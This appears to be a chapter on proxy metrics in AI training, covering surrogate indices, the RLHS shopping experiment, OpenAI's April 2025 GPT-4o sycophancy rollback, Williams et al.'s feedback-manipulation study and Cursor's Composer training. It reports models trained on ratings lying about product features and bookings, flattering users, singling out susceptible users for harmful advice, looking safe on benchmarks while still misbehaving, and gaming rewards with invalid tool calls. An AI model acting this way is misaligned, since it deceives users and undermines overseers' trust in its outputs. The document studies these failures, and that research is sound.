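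The surrogacy condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the short-term measures. For example, smaller classes might raise earnings by improving social skills that the tests miss. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the condition can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, because those measures and the outcome may have a hidden common cause. People with plenty of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. Estimates from past records then exaggerate the effect of extra use this week on retention. A change can even increase use while reducing retention, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

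Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome, so the data cannot show whether the conditions hold. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company uses clicks on an advertisement as the surrogate for sales. Its records come from informative advertisements, where people who click often buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the index predicts sales that never happen. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error, although someone could design an advertisement to increase that too.

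### Choosing a measure for a noisy experiment

A surrogate that tracks the outcome closely may still be a poor choice if it is very noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, study this problem for A/B tests, in which an online platform shows different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. They want the *measured* effect on the short-term metric to track the *true* effect on the long-term outcome, and define the quality of a metric as the correlation between the two:

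quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the metric's true effects)

The numerator measures how well the metric would track the outcome in an infinitely large test. Dividing by the denominator lowers this value to account for noise, which is inversely proportional to the number of users.

For example, suppose true effects on long-term use have a correlation of 0.8 with true effects on return visits, but only 0.5 with true effects on clicks. Suppose also that return visits are much noisier. In a test with a million users, the noise variance is four times the variance of the true effects for return visits, and a quarter of it for clicks.

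| Users in the test | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 4 million | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 16 million | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better metric in tests with up to about 2.2 million users, and return visits are better in larger tests. The break-even rule in the first section describes the same trade-off.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 real tests on a recommendation system, each with roughly a million to a hundred million users. They do not name their three starting metrics. The normalised agreement score below is based on the number of tests in which the metric and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions.

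| Metric | Tests with a significant change | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Fixed mixture of the three | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Mixture adjusted to the size of each test | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Metric 1 agreed well with the long-term outcome but seldom detected an effect, so Metric 2 had the higher quality despite its weaker agreement. The adjusted mixture gives more weight to noisy, well-aligned metrics in larger tests, but its advantage over the fixed mixture is small. Under the researchers' statistical model, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect only about 60 per cent of the time, although many of the errors would involve effects too small to matter.

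Past tests can overstate how well a short-term metric predicts a long-term outcome. If one group happens to contain more active users, both its clicks and its long-term use will be higher, even when the change being tested does nothing. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but noise raises the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. One remedy is to split each test's users at random and compare the short-term metric in one half with the outcome in the other. A developer who wants to know whether user ratings predict later satisfaction could do the same with past versions of a model.

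### How often early results mislead

Most early results from online experiments point in the right direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests with the effects measured at day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, though much of that agreement may come from changes with no clear effect at either date. The early data identified between 65 and 79 per cent of the changes that were significantly beneficial at day 63.

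Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants considered reversals rare, and thought that published accounts exaggerate their frequency because a reversal makes a better story. They also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Changes to the quality of content were one of the areas where they thought reversals more likely:

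| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook removed quality checks from some users' ranking | Views of content up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |

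Users need time to notice that a feed has become worse or has become worth returning to. The quality of a chatbot's advice can be just as hard to judge immediately.

The Netflix result is also of limited use for reinforcement learning. Product teams usually make one change at a time, for their own reasons, and then measure its effect, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the measure. Sigerson and colleagues describe a small version of this, which they call "metric gaming". A team finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60, so it sends users a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 goes up, but it no longer means that people like the product.

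A field experiment in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows how much the choice of what to optimise can matter. The long-term outcome was revenue over 18 months. A targeting policy optimised for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Optimising for the surrogate index gave better results, and after the first month the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

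### When the adviser shapes the expectation

Advice creates a particular problem for short-term ratings because it changes what people expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the value of a conversation as the sum of everything good or bad that happens to the user afterwards, with later events discounted. They compare two estimates of that sum:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

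hindsight value = expected utility, given a model of the world that does not take the conversation as input

Someone who rates an adviser before seeing the outcome can only report the foresight value. If the adviser says a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a sharp picture and gives a high rating, whether or not the claim is true. Liang and colleagues study mistaken predictions about the future, whereas Lang and Forré's evaluators misjudged what a robot hand had already done.

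In surrogate terms, the advice is the treatment, the rating is the short-term measure and how well the purchase turns out is the outcome. The surrogacy condition requires that, once you know the rating, knowing the advice doesn't help you predict the outcome. It fails here because the advice also affects the outcome through what the customer buys. Among customers who give five stars, those who heard the truth will be happier with their purchase than those who heard a lie.

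Suppose 60 of an honest adviser's 100 customers are satisfied at once. Of these, 90 per cent turn out to have what they need, as do 20 per cent of the 40 dissatisfied customers, for a total of 62. A new adviser tells another 100 customers that every product meets every requirement, and 95 of them are satisfied at once. An index based on the honest adviser's records predicts that about 87 will have what they need. If only 40 per cent of the 95 satisfied customers do, along with 20 per cent of the dissatisfied ones, the true number is 39.

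### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop. Each customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. The shop offered three options in one of ten product categories. Each option had a price and eight features, and each feature's description could be favourable, unfavourable or missing. The adviser could see the full list, but the customer had to ask about it.

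The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, and two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the advisers. The customer talked to an adviser, reasoned about the options and bought one or none. It also visited a second shop and said which of the two had served it better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

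In the standard version, the customer compared the shops straight after the conversations. In the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The 70B model simulated this outcome too. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight* because the customer learns nothing about the products they didn't buy. Under *oracle hindsight*, the customer gets full information.

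The experiment measured true utility by a fixed rule:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product without the required feature scores −1
- buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77. The rule does not depend on any judge's opinion, although the simulated customer chooses which products to buy.

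The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the model both with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |
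| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. A purchase can't score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The adviser had learned to claim that products had features they didn't have. The adviser trained on simulated outcomes was more likely to say that no option was suitable.

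PPO did more damage than DPO when the ratings were immediate. PPO generates new conversations during training, which probably helps it find claims that please customers, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the PPO adviser, which was the worst of the four.

Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. The effects of training on the shopping task also carried over to other tasks. On one test of hallucination, training Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings lowered its question-answering accuracy from 57 to 50 per cent, while training on simulated outcomes raised it slightly, to 58 per cent.

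### Ratings from real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the Llama-3-8B advisers, half with each version. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Afterwards, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

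| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This clearly violates the surrogacy condition. The two advisers received practically the same immediate rating, yet their customers' true utility differed by 0.59. Even when we know a customer's rating, we can therefore predict their outcome much better if we also know which adviser they used. Even millions of immediate ratings could not have shown which adviser was better.

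The later ratings were noisier, at least for the adviser trained on immediate ratings, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.55 after the outcome and 0.94 before it. But the gap between the advisers was now more than a point. With the spread seen in the study, about 13 later ratings per adviser would make the gap twice its standard error.

The reliability of immediate ratings also depended on the adviser. They correlated with true utility for the adviser trained on simulated outcomes, but there was no significant correlation for the other. A developer who validated immediate ratings on the first adviser, which was more honest, would have had good evidence for using them but would have been wrong to rely on them for the other adviser.

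The study covered ten scenarios with prewritten adviser answers, so its 200 participants provide less independent evidence than a sample of that size normally would. The typical participant finished in about five minutes. Nobody spent money or had to use a bad television, and the "outcome" was a message on a screen. Non-buyers learned nothing new before their second rating, so the study could not measure the regret of people who were wrongly talked out of a purchase.

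### Error that the policy can influence

A simulated outcome is itself a proxy, and it may be biased. Liang and colleagues reply that errors in the simulation do not depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser has no incentive to distort anything. This reply rests on a distinction that applies to every proxy in the earlier sections. Write the proxy score for response y to prompt x as

score(x, y) = true value(x, y) + error(x, y)

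An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels when training compares them. If the error varies with the response, the policy can raise its score by moving towards responses with larger upward errors. A judge's preference for long answers and a customer's misplaced confidence are both errors of this kind. Random slips by raters also become such errors once a reward model has learned from them.

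The reply is correct as long as the purchase stays the same. An adviser's praise for a television does not improve its simulated picture quality. But the adviser influences which product the customer buys. Suppose laptop A has a true utility of 0.8 and laptop B has 0.6, but the simulation gives A 0.6 and B 0.7. An adviser trained on these simulated outcomes gets more reward for selling B. If the truth would lead customers to choose A, the adviser has an incentive to lie.

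Simulated outcomes still limit how much customers can lose. If the simulation is never off by more than ε for any product, steering customers to the product with the best simulated outcome leaves them at most 2ε worse off than the best product would. In the laptop example, ε is 0.2 and the loss is 0.2. With immediate ratings, the error is limited only by what the adviser can get a customer to believe, and training will push the adviser to increase it.

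Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate simulation by having the adviser's own small model produce the outcomes. Under PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the 70B model and −0.71 for immediate ratings. The gap between 0.12 and 0.18 is not much larger than the measurement uncertainty. The result is encouraging, but the simulation only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting the effects of a medical treatment or a change of career would be much harder.

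The adviser can also exploit whatever the simulated outcome leaves out. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. An adviser trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so nothing in the outcome showed the customer that they had paid $180 more than they needed to. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight can leave an incentive to deceive customers about the options they did not choose.

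Their theory covers a different problem, which is stopping the clock too early. If each step's reward lies within a range of width R and later steps count for less by a factor of γ, ignoring everything after step N changes the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum possible difference of 10. This error therefore shrinks quickly as the wait gets longer. The result assumes that the outcomes up to step N are real or correctly simulated, so it does not cover inaccurate simulations.

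Relying on a simulated customer is another weakness. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations. The 70B model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75 per cent, and taking the majority hides how much the 30 people disagreed. The human study is better evidence because it shows that the advisers' effects on simulated customers carried over to real ones.

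### Evidence from real outcomes

Later work has measured delayed effects on real users rather than in a simulated shop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. But when the conversation showed that a user's value judgements or actions had in fact been distorted, ratings were well below average, and these users often expressed regret. This resembles the drop in ratings after the outcome in Liang and colleagues' study.

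In cases of reality distortion, by contrast, ratings stayed above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. A user may never discover that a belief is false, whereas someone who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives. Asking for a rating later helps only if the user has learned something in the meantime. These comparisons are also observational, so differences between the users may explain part of the pattern.

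*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which people talked to AI that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. Users' mood, measured just before and after each conversation, improved by about 2.5 percentage points more with the relationship-seeking AI, though this benefit shrank over repeated sessions. A developer who selected models by users' mood after a chat would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI, even though the researchers found no improvement in longer-term psychosocial health.

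*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further evidence that training on immediate ratings makes a model indifferent to the truth, but it is not an independent replication because it reuses the adviser models that Liang and colleagues trained. None of these three follow-ups trained an assistant on real delayed outcomes, so the benefit of doing so is still a prediction from simulated shops.

Collecting such outcomes would be slower than asking for a thumbs-up, the kind of signal OpenAI used in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, but a developer would not need them for every conversation. It could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the advice had worked, and use their answers to correct the immediate ratings in the way described for AI judges. How far the immediate ratings reduced the number of follow-up answers needed would depend on the correlation between the two ratings. For an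 adviser like the one trained on immediate ratings, the reduction would be close to zero.

The sample also has to include people who stopped using the product. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss inactive ones entirely. A follow-up question inside the app has the same flaw, since users who left because of bad advice will never see it.

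## User ratings in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Together, the two posts describe in unusual detail how OpenAI added an easily collected but biased proxy to its training and then relied on a similar one to decide whether to release the result.

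### What the update changed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

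One user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the updated model answered that the plan had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI itself described more serious effects, saying that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

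The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

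The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI said in its April post that it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models, so the change may have been to make the ratings a separate reward.

### How a small weight can change the winner

OpenAI's posts do not reveal the weights or how it combined the signals. The simplest way would be a weighted sum:

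reward = (1 − w) · primary score + w · thumbs score

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid response 0.80 and a flattering one 0.77. Among users who press a button, 60 per cent would give the candid response a thumbs-up and 87 per cent the flattering one, so the thumbs scores are 0.60 and 0.87. These numbers are illustrative. The values in the last column of the table come from the exact solution in the first section, with β = 0.01 and a starting model that writes both responses equally often.

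| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid | Flattering | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.790 | 95% |

The flattering response scores higher overall once w exceeds g / (g + h), where g is the candid response's lead on the primary signal and h is the flattering response's lead on thumbs. Here this threshold is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.10. The threshold is low because the two responses differ nine times as much on thumbs as on the primary signal.

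OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but the changes could still have caused harm together. If three changes each shifted 4 per cent of the weight to signals that favour flattery as strongly as thumbs ratings do, any one of them alone would leave the candid response ahead, but all three would bring w to 0.12 and put the flattering response ahead.

OpenAI called its account of the causes an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic. The March version predated the new reward signal, so that signal cannot be the only cause.

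### A/B tests against expert impressions

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy before launch. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users,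 and later called this the wrong decision.

Suppose an A/B test is so large that chance no longer matters, but users' liking for flattery raises the new version's win rate by 8 percentage points. By the break-even rule, unbiased experts would give a more accurate estimate after only about 39 comparisons (0.25 / 0.08²). However, OpenAI's testers gave general impressions instead of labelled comparisons, and their concern with style may itself have been a bias.

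The A/B test was also weak evidence about this particular fault, because users were likely to approve of a more flattering model as well as a better one. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Users approve of 95 per cent of good updates and 90 per cent of sycophantic ones, while testers object to 20 per cent of good updates and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones. A favourable A/B test then lowers the probability of sycophancy only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. An objection from the testers raises it to 24 per cent, if the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent.

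On these numbers, about three out of four updates that testers object to would be fine, so a developer that cancelled all of them would lose many good updates. But a 24 per cent risk justifies a few more days of testing. Experts could, for instance, have compared a few hundred pairs of responses to people asking for advice, without knowing which version of the model wrote each response. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

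Daily return rates take longer to measure than a thumbs-up but can have the same bias, since people may come back for the flattery. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. In either case, heavy use is poor evidence that a chatbot benefits its users.

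### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

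OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback in training "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is a step towards the hindsight ratings described in the previous section.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Human preference data favours agreement, though less than the incident might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

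Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like thumbs data, since its voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own questions. Its result suggests that a reward based on users' ratings would favour flattery more than one based on ratings from annotators asked to consider values, although none of the datasets contains thumbs ratings.

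People like some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), developed with 877 participants, separates sycophancy into excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the model and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were ambiguous. This may help explain why A/B testers liked the April update but many other users complained about it, since enthusiasm can earn a thumbs-up in a single reply but seem fawning after a dozen.

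Most sycophancy probably begins before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of their training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, each model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, these models learned from fixed datasets, not live user ratings. A new reward can also make one version of a model noticeably more sycophantic than the last, even if most of its sycophancy comes from earlier training.

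Memory, another part of the April update, may have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user immediately before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

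### Policies that single out susceptible users

Five months before the update, a simulation had shown that training on user ratings could lead to much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only individual responses marked good or bad, not comparisons between responses. The simulation had roughly 128,000 starting situations, covering therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

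In the first experiments, harmful responses could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging destructive habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also agreed with extreme political opinions more than before.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, with background descriptions implying they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still treated everyone else appropriately.

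A policy can respond differently to different prompts, so the well-behaved majority does not cancel the minority's effect. In the exact solution from the first section, the best mix of responses to a prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is. If the prompts reveal which users are susceptible, the highest-scoring policy flatters them and is honest with the rest. A smaller minority supplies fewer training examples, which may slow learning, but the incentive to flatter them stays the same.

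Overall averages can easily miss this kind of harm. If a policy's responses become 50 points worse for the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible, its average score falls by only one point. A random sample of 100 users has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. In Williams and colleagues' tests, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

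The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

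The study used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The simulated ratings were also the only reward, whereas OpenAI's thumbs signal was one of several. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can produce when no other reward counteracts them, but not how often this happens in a product. They still make it important to look at small groups of users separately. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That was about 560,000 people, but a random sample of 1,000 users would have an even chance of including none of them.

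### Later measurements and current practice

Sycophancy also appeared in other models, including those from other companies. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models approved of the behaviour in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum's users had judged it inappropriate.

When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and made the score part of the reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). In offline tests, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. These tests may overstate the improvement if they use the same kind of score as the training did. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. The A/B results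 are better evidence, though OpenAI called them preliminary.

OpenAI still learns from users. The GPT-5 component that chooses which model answers a question trains continuously on which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In a later post, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. For an update in October 2025, it also worked with more than 170 outside mental health experts and reported a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations.

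OpenAI still has a commercial incentive to optimise for the proxy. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

The coding company Cursor has published the most detailed recent account of training on live user responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions to the company's Composer model into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The signal is noisy, so each round uses billions of tokens of interaction. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.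 Whether users keep an edit is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, because they have had some time to find out whether the code works.

Composer nevertheless learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. Later it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

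Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. That is plausible for code, where a user who receives a broken program has reason to complain, but less reassuring for personal advice, where a flattered user may be happy with the response. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its models take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.
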